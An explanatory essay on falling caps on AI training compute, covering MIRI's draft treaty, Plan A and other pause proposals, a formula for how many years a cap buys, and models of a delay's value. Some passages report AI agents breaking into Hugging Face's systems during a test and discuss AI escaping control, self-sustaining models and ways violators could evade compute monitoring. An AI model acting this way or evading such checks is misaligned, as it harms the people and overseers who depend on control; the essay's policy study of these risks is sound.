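# What a falling cap on AI training compute is worth if it only buys time

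## What a falling compute cap is and what its proposers want the time for

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence model. A falling cap is one that the authorities lower over the years, because better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. Proposers mostly want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. They want to delay it until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Even some supporters doubt that a cap could hold for good, but they think the years before it fails would be worth having.

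### Why the cap has to fall

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on, then multiplying by six. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion, or about 10^24 FLOP.

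More training compute generally makes a model more capable, and large amounts of it are hard to hide. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines TSMC needs to make them. A training run's compute, measured in FLOP, is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. Inspectors who know where the chips are can therefore work out how large a training run anyone could carry out.

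Inspectors have nothing comparable to check for algorithms, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Algorithmic progress can be measured as the factor g by which the compute needed for a given level of AI capability shrinks each year. A capability that requires C FLOP today requires C / g^t after t years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, take g to be 3 based on the historical record, though other estimates differ. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^24 FLOP today would require 3.3 × 10^23 next year and about 4 × 10^21 in five years. If the cap stayed at 10^24 for those five years, it would by the end allow models that require 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. To keep capability constant, a regulator would have to divide the cap by g every year.

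Real progress is also less steady than the formula implies. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. If someone found another advance of that size, a regulator lowering the cap on a fixed schedule would immediately fall about two years behind and might not know it.

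### The terms of MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, believe that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher and his co-authors, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states would join later. MIRI's *Summary* sets out the treaty's fifteen articles.

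The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report their code, data and expected FLOP to a Coalition Technical Body, and both American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run. The Technical Body monitors the training and can pause it. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a more useful one, has its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, presumably because a developer could otherwise keep improving a powerful model from before the agreement.

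These limits are low enough that the draft would have forbidden the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Existing models would stay in use. Scher and colleagues argue that the strict limits are justified because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and setting the threshold too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

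Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to move them into monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the yardstick; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The limit is set there so that someone with a legal private cluster could break the prohibition only very slowly. An H100 at about half its rated speed performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. With g at 3, though, the same assurance requires lowering the limit to five chips after one year and two after two years, and after three years a single H100 would be too much.

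That is why the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on more capable or much more efficient general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. They do not cover narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think inspectors could enforce the restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

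If the restrictions worked perfectly, g would drop to 1 and the cap would never have to fall, but MIRI does not count on that. The Technical Body would test new models to revise the thresholds. In an emergency, its Director-General could change them for up to thirty days before needing approval from the Executive Council, which at first would include only the United States and China. The draft has no timetable for lowering the limit, but it gives an authority the power and duty to keep the limit in step with algorithmic progress, which makes it a falling cap in the strict sense.

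A cap on training alone is enough only if no existing model is dangerous merely to run. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, outlines a very similar regime that would leave inference, the running of finished models, unrestricted as long as those models could not cause a catastrophe. Once a model could, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, down to small clusters. The condition looks less likely to hold than it did when MIRI published. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

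MIRI wants the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, rather than for a fixed number of years. Scher and colleagues say this could take "potentially decades". They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they see no way to know in advance that five would be enough. The time is mainly for alignment research, and they would want the field to have years of demonstrated success before anyone lifted the restrictions. They reject the shortcut of having early AI systems do the research, because those systems may be too weak for the problem or may not be trustworthy. MIRI also wants governments to use the time to strengthen international coordination and make critical infrastructure more resilient.

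### Ten years, or one

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2040: Plan A in July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on whether rivals can keep such deals, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and research is open to view. Semafor reported that the purpose is to give the industry time to build some scaffolding around safe development.

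The level of capability at which AI development stops matters as much as the dates. Plan A lets AI reach expert level, so researchers would have expert-level systems to help them during the five-year pause. MIRI wants to stop well before that, because such systems could automate AI research and set off very rapid progress, known as an intelligence explosion. Each side accepts the risk that the other most wants to avoid. MIRI would leave the alignment problem to human researchers, while Plan A would allow expert-level systems to exist before anyone is sure how to control them.

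Under Plan A, compute keeps growing during the pause while the governments hold algorithms back, which is nearly the reverse of a falling cap. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a variant he calls "Plan A*", in which governments heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve at whatever pace remains possible. He thinks this could buy 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. His variant is much closer to a compute cap, though his brief description does not say whether the limit would come down as algorithms improved.

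More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper in October 2026 on what they call a hardwired pause, which would build the limit into the chips. Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train new frontier models to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training requires. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones came in. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, one of the authors, told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years, provided both the United States and China took part. In Mint, he, Fithian and the economist Barry Eichengreen put its length at "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

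They are less specific than MIRI about what they want the decade for. They stress that it would spare the world overwhelming disruption to society and national security, while businesses kept profiting from existing models. Internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep some training-capable chips for declared research.

The design has a gap at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates manufacturing inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years, and cautions that engineers could probably repurpose some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. Until inference chips that are harder to repurpose exist, the pause depends on finding and watching the old chips, as MIRI's draft does. After that, the compute available for training shrinks as the old chips disappear. This is not strictly a falling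 cap, because nobody adjusts a legal limit to match algorithmic progress, but that progress would weaken it in the same way. The authors warn that cheating gets easier to hide as training gets more efficient.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had a much shorter stop in mind in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). He proposed the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment, so that humanity has more time to prepare. This would be one deep cut with an end date. The short duration fits the size of the cut rather well: at a g of 3, two years of algorithmic progress make up a factor of nine, which nearly cancels a 90 percent reduction and leaves most of a 99 percent reduction in place. (In practice progress would probably be slower, since researchers need compute for their experiments.)

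Amodei wants a similar amount of time but proposes gentler means. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks people can learn an almost endless amount about those dangers from today's models. If developers spent "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, he argues, they could greatly reduce the risk, and the public would have more time to deliberate. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training, and his plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access.

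On 30 November 2026 he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles for legislation, including speed limits against fully automated self-improvement. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself. It has also delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. None of this limits training compute, and Amodei still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes "evolving limits" on how capable AI may become relative to people, but also gives no figure for compute.

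Amodei's year or two is far too little time for Plan A. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. He does not believe researchers are a year or two from aligning superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time he wants, so he concludes that the slowdown probably has to be international.

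His colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) nevertheless see a use for a single year. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that each company use no more than 15 percent of its compute for research into greater capabilities; the company in their worked example starts at 64 percent. They estimate that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The rule limits a share of each company's compute and sets no ceiling on a training run, so it too falls outside the strict definition. They don't expect a year to be enough by itself, and would use it to put Plan A or MIRI's agreement in place. On this view, a short delay is worth little unless diplomats can use it to agree on a longer one.

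### Where governments stand

No government has come close to adopting any of this. Both the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on governments' power to halt AI systems, recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September proposal on the day it appeared. President Trump responded that week by calling the whole thing a conspiracy, as ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* summarized it.

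Washington has taken small steps since then, but none towards a cap. Amodei credits the White House with a voluntary accord that recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and with a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. In Congress, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's first reading, in *AI #179 Part 2*, is that the bill would largely turn existing state rules on safety reporting into federal law and add an emergency shutdown authority. These measures fall well short of a standing limit on training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, describes American regulation as heading towards release delays, under which companies would hold finished models back for safety tests while continuing internal development at full speed.

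Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The hardwired pause paper covers only the case in which Washington and Beijing both want to stop and each can check on the other. Holliday told Nautilus that the politics could shift within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, read the November elections as a sign that American voters already want a pause, and urged politicians to target the chips.

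Suppose he is right and governments adopt a falling cap. As the cap comes down, it approaches the enforcement floor, the amount of compute below which inspectors cannot reliably detect or prevent a training run. The forum post *is a pause enforceable new paper out* suggests that every such policy may have a floor like this. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement may not last long enough, and that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a hidden project builds superintelligence against the risk of tearing up the agreement and building it themselves. A commenter on Plan A says that its authors also expect the treaty to collapse eventually and the arms race to resume. If a cap ends that way, its supporters cannot justify it by the safety of a world that keeps it, so they have to say what people would get done in the meantime that they would not have done otherwise, and whether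 the world would be better prepared for a race that restarts after ten years than it was for the race the cap interrupted.

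## How many years a falling cap can buy

A falling cap stops working once the compute needed for a dangerous system drops to the enforcement floor. If such a system needs C FLOP today and the floor is F, that happens after t years, when C / g^t equals F. Solving for t gives:

years bought = log(C / F) / log(g)

The top of the fraction measures how far the danger lies above the floor today, and the bottom measures how fast better algorithms close that distance. Because both are logarithms, every factor of ten between C and F adds the same amount of time, which is 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.3 years if g is 6, and just under seven months if g is 60.

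### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous system would need 5 × 10^27 FLOP today, though nobody knows the real figure. Fithian thinks GPT-6 Astra took at least about 100,000 chips running for four to six months. At the speed of an H100, those chips would perform between 1 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The assumed figure is therefore a few times the compute used at the current frontier, or closer to it if OpenAI used faster chips.

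The largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, just under 16 H100s, performs about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If that is the floor, the danger level is 10,000 times higher, and the gap closes in 8.4 years at a g of 3, 5.1 years at 6 and 2.2 years at 60.

Most of that time comes from how low the cap starts, and little comes from lowering it afterwards. MIRI's cap starts at 10^24 FLOP, only twice the floor. If g is 3 and regulators never lowered the cap, the compute needed to train the assumed system would still take 7.8 years to fall below it. Lowering the cap to the floor would add less than eight months. With a looser starting cap of 10^26 FLOP, the delay would be 3.6 years if the cap stayed fixed, and lowering it to the floor would add another 4.8 years.

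The formula slightly overstates the delay, because the dangerous system would have taken some time to arrive without a cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) cites a finding that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. At that rate, and with a g of 3, developers would get from 10^27 to the equivalent of 5 × 10^27 in about eight months without a cap. The cap therefore delays the system by 7.7 years rather than 8.4.

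Sixteen chips is also an optimistic floor. A violator who trained for two years instead of one would double F, which would take more than seven months off the 8.4 years at a g of 3. If a government hid 16,000 H100s from the inspectors, F would rise a thousandfold and the 8.4 years would shrink to 2.1.

Better monitoring could keep the floor low, but much of the technology is immature. According to Ansari, software that looks at signals like power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Meters built into the chips could count operations and stop a run at its limit. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop these meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.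 If work began when the cap did, the meters would be widespread five and a half to eight years later. With a g of 6, the gap in the example would already have closed by then.

### How fast the gap closes

Peter Barnett, a co-author of MIRI's draft, reports in *The Closing Window* that estimates of g run from 3 to 60. The 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, and the 60 from a 2025 analysis by Scher. The 6 in the example is a middle case. This twentyfold spread in g changes the number of years a cap buys by a factor of almost four.

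Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. An estimate that covers only this stage misses the gains from post-training, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) notes that these are substantial. Better training data also lets a model do more with the same compute. For a cap, it seems right to count all of these gains, because a hidden project would use every improvement it could get. This makes a figure of 3 look low.

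There is also reason to discount the highest figures, because some small models may have improved so quickly by learning from the outputs of much larger ones. If nobody could train larger models, that source of progress would eventually run out.

MIRI thinks a halt may need to last decades. For the gap in the example to last even two, g would have to be about 1.6. If g is actually 3, governments would need to cut algorithmic progress by a little over half, measured on a logarithmic scale, to bring it down to 1.6. If g is 60, they would need to cut it by almost 90 percent.

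### Whether governments can slow the algorithms

Suppose restrictions on research made one year's gains take two years. A g of 3 would fall to the square root of 3, or about 1.7, and the time bought would double. The example's 8.4 years would become 16.8, its 5.1 years 10.3, and its 2.2 years 4.5. To double the time through inspection instead, governments would have to lower the floor by another factor of 10,000, to the amount of compute a single H100 performs in about fourteen hours.

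A cap might do some of this slowing by itself, since researchers need compute to try out their ideas. Barnett's *Compute Requirements* study measured how much they have needed in the past. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used. For each one, he added up the compute of all the models trained in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

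Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the innovations took negligible total computation. These were mostly faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors did not have to train a whole model to show that the result was as good. Some of the nine still required many chips at once. The developers of ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, used hardware equal to about fifty H100s.

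Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. They could have developed about half of them if regulators had limited experiments to eight H100s, or to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He draws a similar conclusion about American export controls, because rival countries probably already have enough chips to keep finding better algorithms.

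By the formula, losing half of all progress would double the years, but there are several reasons not to expect that large an effect. Both of Barnett's test caps are tighter than MIRI's limits. He also counts an innovation as lost if its original experiments exceeded the cap, although the researchers might have managed with smaller experiments or by running their hardware for longer. And he doesn't measure how much each innovation contributed, so the half that a cap blocked could account for most of the progress or very little of it.

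Other limitations suggest that the cap would slow progress more. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and later tests at large scale often take much more compute than the first demonstration. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of computation, the total computation used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year and the hardware by a factor of 2.14. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But the trends reflect what researchers with plenty of chips chose to use, which may be far more than they needed. The cap seems likely to slow progress somewhat, but a government that planned on a halving would be interpreting the evidence very favorably.

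In *The Closing Window*, Barnett writes that governments would probably need legal restrictions on the research itself to restrain AI for more than a few months. He expects these to be hard to enforce across borders. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers may also keep them out of its classified research. Even a state with no secret program would have to convince its rivals that it had none. Capable researchers are few, so others might notice if a government recruited the best of them for secret work, which would help inspectors.

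### What could shorten the estimate

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts them into four groups. Each group would affect a different part of the formula.

| Group | Ways to lose control | Effect on the years bought |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips spread too widely to track; new chip production becomes too hard to track; operators defeat the monitoring | Raises the floor |
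| Training thresholds | Training across many sites; continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and heavier use of compute at inference; failure of research restrictions | Raises the floor or g, or cuts C in one step |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can survive without human help | Makes a limit on training insufficient |
| Politics | Dependence on AI; company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence; geopolitical change | Prevents or ends the agreement |

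Distributed training would let a violator combine many small clusters that are each legal. Linking a hundred of the clusters in the example without losing efficiency would raise F by a factor of 100. That would halve the time bought at any value of g, leaving 4.2 years when g is 3 and about a year when g is 60. Real networks would lose some efficiency, but AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the loss. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unregistered clusters or by having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, though a competent violator might be able to disguise it.

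If a new paradigm let someone train AI with a hundredth of the compute, the example would immediately lose 4.2 years at a g of 3. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, as current reasoning models do, which would bring the danger closer without any change in training. This may matter less than it seems, because if dangerous results took a great deal of computation, the violator would need a large cluster, and inspectors would already be watching those.

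AI systems that could do AI research would probably shorten the estimate the most. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the trained model can run on a cluster of only a few. Automated researchers could therefore run on an unregistered cluster, and inspectors could not detect them through interviews or travel records. If such systems tripled the logarithmic rate, g would rise from 3 to 27 and the 8.4 years would fall to 2.8. The automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, which would limit the speedup. Barnett's catalog suggests that this may not limit it much, since a small cluster would have been enough for many past innovations.

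Creating such a model would also be very hard to undo. The parameters of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, and developers save many copies during ordinary training. Nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Barnett rates five of the fifteen developments as almost impossible to reverse: the three involving dangerous models, plus continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms. He adds that there may be no visible point of no return. Regulators cannot measure C directly, so the gap could close without anyone noticing.

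### The risk that politics ends the cap first

The calculation so far assumes that governments enforce the cap for as long as enforcement can work, but they may well stop sooner. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write Plan A, considers this the biggest risk of going too slowly. His *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares two earlier arms control efforts. The START and New START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, until tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that governments should plan to get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

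Alexander treats technical progress as a separate, slower threat that becomes pressing over a few decades. The formula gives that much time only if g is far below its historical value. Alexander's timeline is compatible with the formula under Plan A, which includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, but would not be under a cap that did not restrict research.

A supplement to Plan A on the decline of the deal estimates a chance of about 50 percent that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within its first ten years. This is a judgment about an agreement nobody has tried, and the precedents are too few and too different to support a precise figure. The estimate is also for Plan A's kind of slowdown, in which both countries keep getting richer from better AI. MIRI's cap would require them to give up more, which might make them more likely to abandon it.

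If the risk stayed constant, a 50 percent chance of the agreement failing within ten years would correspond to a hazard rate of 6.9 percent a year. The agreement would have a 71 percent chance of lasting five years. On average, it would last 7.2 of the ten years.

The table below applies the same rate to the worked example. In it, the cap ends when the technical gap closes or the agreement fails, whichever comes first.

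| Algorithmic progress per year | Years until the gap closes | Expected years, allowing for political failure | Expected years if restrictions halve the logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 8.4 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| 6x | 5.1 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| 60x | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

If algorithms improve quickly, the risk of the agreement failing hardly affects the expected delay, because the cap becomes useless before the agreement has had much time to fail. Halving the logarithmic rate of improvement then nearly doubles the expected delay. At a g of 3, the same slowdown adds 8.4 years to the technical limit but only 3.5 to the expected delay, since many agreements would fail before the extra years began. In that case, diplomats could add more delay by making the agreement last than by slowing research.

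These averages are probably too high for the later years, because the two risks are connected. As training takes less compute, inspectors have to check smaller clusters at more sites, and governments become more likely to refuse them entry. Each side also has less time to respond if the other cheats. The chance of breakdown would then rise as the gap narrowed, instead of staying at 6.9 percent.

Governments can sometimes repair a political failure. Barnett rates the refusal of inspections and the lack of deterrence as reversible, and a later government could sign a new agreement. But the algorithms found in the meantime would still be known. If the cap in the example collapsed after five years and negotiators revived it at once, they would have 3.4 years left at a g of 3 and less than two months at a g of 6.

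## How to put a value on a year of delay

A falling cap may give a few years of delay, perhaps a decade, and it could well fail before anyone chooses to end it. The value of those years depends first on how they change the risk of catastrophe, here meaning that AI kills everyone or permanently escapes human control. If the delay leaves that risk unchanged, people get extra years before a possible disaster, but they also wait longer for the benefits if all goes well.

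### The break-even test

Let q be the chance that the cap breaks down before an orderly exit. The cap lowers the overall risk only if

(1 − q) × risk after exit + q × risk after breakdown < risk without a cap

Suppose the risk is 40 percent without a cap and 15 percent after an orderly exit, and that q is 0.5. The expected risk with a cap is then 7.5 percent plus half the risk after breakdown, so the cap helps unless the risk after breakdown exceeds 65 percent. Governments could therefore be right to try a cap even if its breakdown would leave the world much worse off than having no cap.

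Rearranging the formula gives how much a breakdown can raise risk before the cap stops being worthwhile. This limit equals the odds of an orderly exit, (1 − q) / q, times the reduction in risk from an orderly exit. In the example, that reduction is 25 percentage points, and the limit falls quickly as breakdown becomes more likely.

| Chance of breakdown | Highest risk after breakdown at which the cap still helps |
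|---|---|
| 25% | Any |
| 50% | 65% |
| 75% | 48% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 41% |

When q is close to 1, the orderly exit adds little to the value of the delay, so that value depends almost entirely on whether the world is safer when the cap breaks than it was when the cap began.

Planning for a longer cap raises q. If an agreement has a 50 percent chance of failing within ten years and the yearly risk of failure stays constant, it has a 75 percent chance of failing within twenty. Suppose the risk after exit would be 15 percent with a ten-year cap and 5 percent with a twenty-year cap, and that a breakdown always returns the risk to 40 percent. The overall risk is then 27.5 percent for the ten-year plan and about 31 percent for the twenty-year plan, because the longer plan is half as likely to reach its safer exit. MIRI thinks decades may be necessary, so its plan needs either a much sturdier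 agreement than this or a world that gets safer even if the agreement fails.

The right side of the inequality should be the risk given what governments and companies would do without a cap. If milder measures such as Amodei's pacing would lower the risk from 40 to 30 percent on their own, the highest tolerable risk after breakdown at a q of 0.5 falls from 65 to 45 percent. The risk after breakdown also has to include the case in which a covert project ends the cap by building superintelligence first.

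### If only the date changes

Pure postponement is the case in which the cap is certain to break and the risk afterwards is the same as before. The cap would then make no one safer, but the delay might still be good for people alive today.

Suppose someone would live equally long with or without advanced AI, provided there is no catastrophe. A year's delay gives this person one more ordinary year for certain. It takes away one year of life after a successful transition, which the person had only a 60 percent chance of getting if the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent. The delay is worthwhile if the better year is less than 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, times as good as the ordinary one. At a risk of 80 percent, that threshold rises to five times as good.

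How much better could life get through wealth alone? The Stanford economist Charles Jones provides a way to estimate it. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked under what conditions society should continue with AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. In his simplest model, people run the AI for T years. Consumption grows at a rate g while it runs, and each year carries a probability δ of ending the world. They should stop when

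value of a year of life / yearly consumption = g / δ

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left side starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones sets g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, so people should stop when the ratio reaches 10. When that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra income loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after 4.5 years, with 57 percent more consumption and a 4 percent risk. If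 δ is 2 percent, they should never start in either case. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how much the answer depends on the inputs.

His utility functions also apply to pure postponement. With a coefficient of 2, well-being has a ceiling. If life today scores 6, infinite consumption would score 7, so a good year is at most 1.17 times as good as an ordinary one. That is far below the 1.67 that would make waiting a loss at a 40 percent risk. With logarithmic utility, consumption would have to rise 55-fold for the ratio to reach 1.67. So if success brought only wealth, most people alive today would gain from postponing a 40 percent risk, even if the risk stayed the same.

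Houlden (2024), in an extension of Jones's model, looked at a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He assumed 30 percent growth once the AI is running and 2 percent during the pause. The pause raised welfare only with a less curved utility function, and even then only if people discounted the future little or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. The largest gain was about 3 percent of the value of the future, while losses were around 0.4 percent. It may seem odd that people who care less about extra income gain less from the pause. The likely reason is that they would run the AI for only a few years anyway, so a slightly lower yearly risk saves them little. (Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but disclosed in August 2025 that an error in the code had affected those results.)

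Jones finds one big exception to his caution, which is that large risks can become acceptable if AI also lengthens lives. The benefits then come in the same units as the risk, and they don't lose value the way extra income does.

### People who die waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his whole argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on that exception. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could prevent most of those deaths. He takes a person-affecting view, in which only the interests of people who already exist count.

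Bostrom assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He also assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching at once has a probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent.

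These numbers reverse the earlier conclusion about pure postponement. At a 40 percent risk, launching now gives people an average of 840 more years of life. A one-year delay reduces that average by about 20 years, because the average person has roughly a one-in-forty chance of dying before the launch. But if success added only 20 years to life expectancy, a less favorable case that Bostrom considers, the same delay would add about five weeks. So whether pure postponement helps or hurts people now alive depends mainly on whether superintelligence would cure aging, which nobody knows.

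In Bostrom's basic timing model, delay lowers the risk because safety research reduces it by a fixed percentage of its current level each year. The table gives the best delay for some of the combinations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
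| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when the initial risk is high and progress in reducing it is neither slow nor very fast. Launching early is better if progress is slow, because waiting achieves little, or if it is very fast, because the work is soon done. In the 40 percent example, the model's formulas imply that waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than about 3.5 percent of its current level a year, which is only 1.4 percentage points in the first year. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about seven years, which reduces the risk at launch to 19 percent.

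A cap is worth less if it may break. Suppose an orderly exit after ten years would cut the risk from 40 to 15 percent, but the agreement has a 50 percent chance of failing during the decade, which would return the risk to 40 percent. The overall risk falls to 27.5 percent, but average life expectancy rises only from 840 years to about 847, because deaths during the wait cancel nearly all of the benefit. If the exit were certain, life expectancy would rise to 936 years, even though more than a fifth of today's population would die during the ten years.

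Bostrom tests how the best delay depends on the model's assumptions. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years in the basic version. It becomes 11.3 years if people discount future years at 3 percent, and 6.7 years if life after a successful launch is also twice as good. If extra years lose some of their value as lives get longer, it is 8.4 years. Changing the death rate can matter more. In a version where researchers make rapid progress once the finished system exists and slower progress later, the best pause at an initial risk of 80 percent is 6.3 years. It would fall to 2.6 years if dangerous AI applications doubled the death rate in the meantime, and rise to 18 years if medicine cut deaths to the post-launch level without superintelligence.

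Every death that medical AI prevents during a delay reduces the harm of waiting, so a cap's designers have a reason to allow as much medical AI as they safely can. MIRI's draft exempts narrow medical applications, which would help. Bostrom expects medical AI to help little in the short run, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

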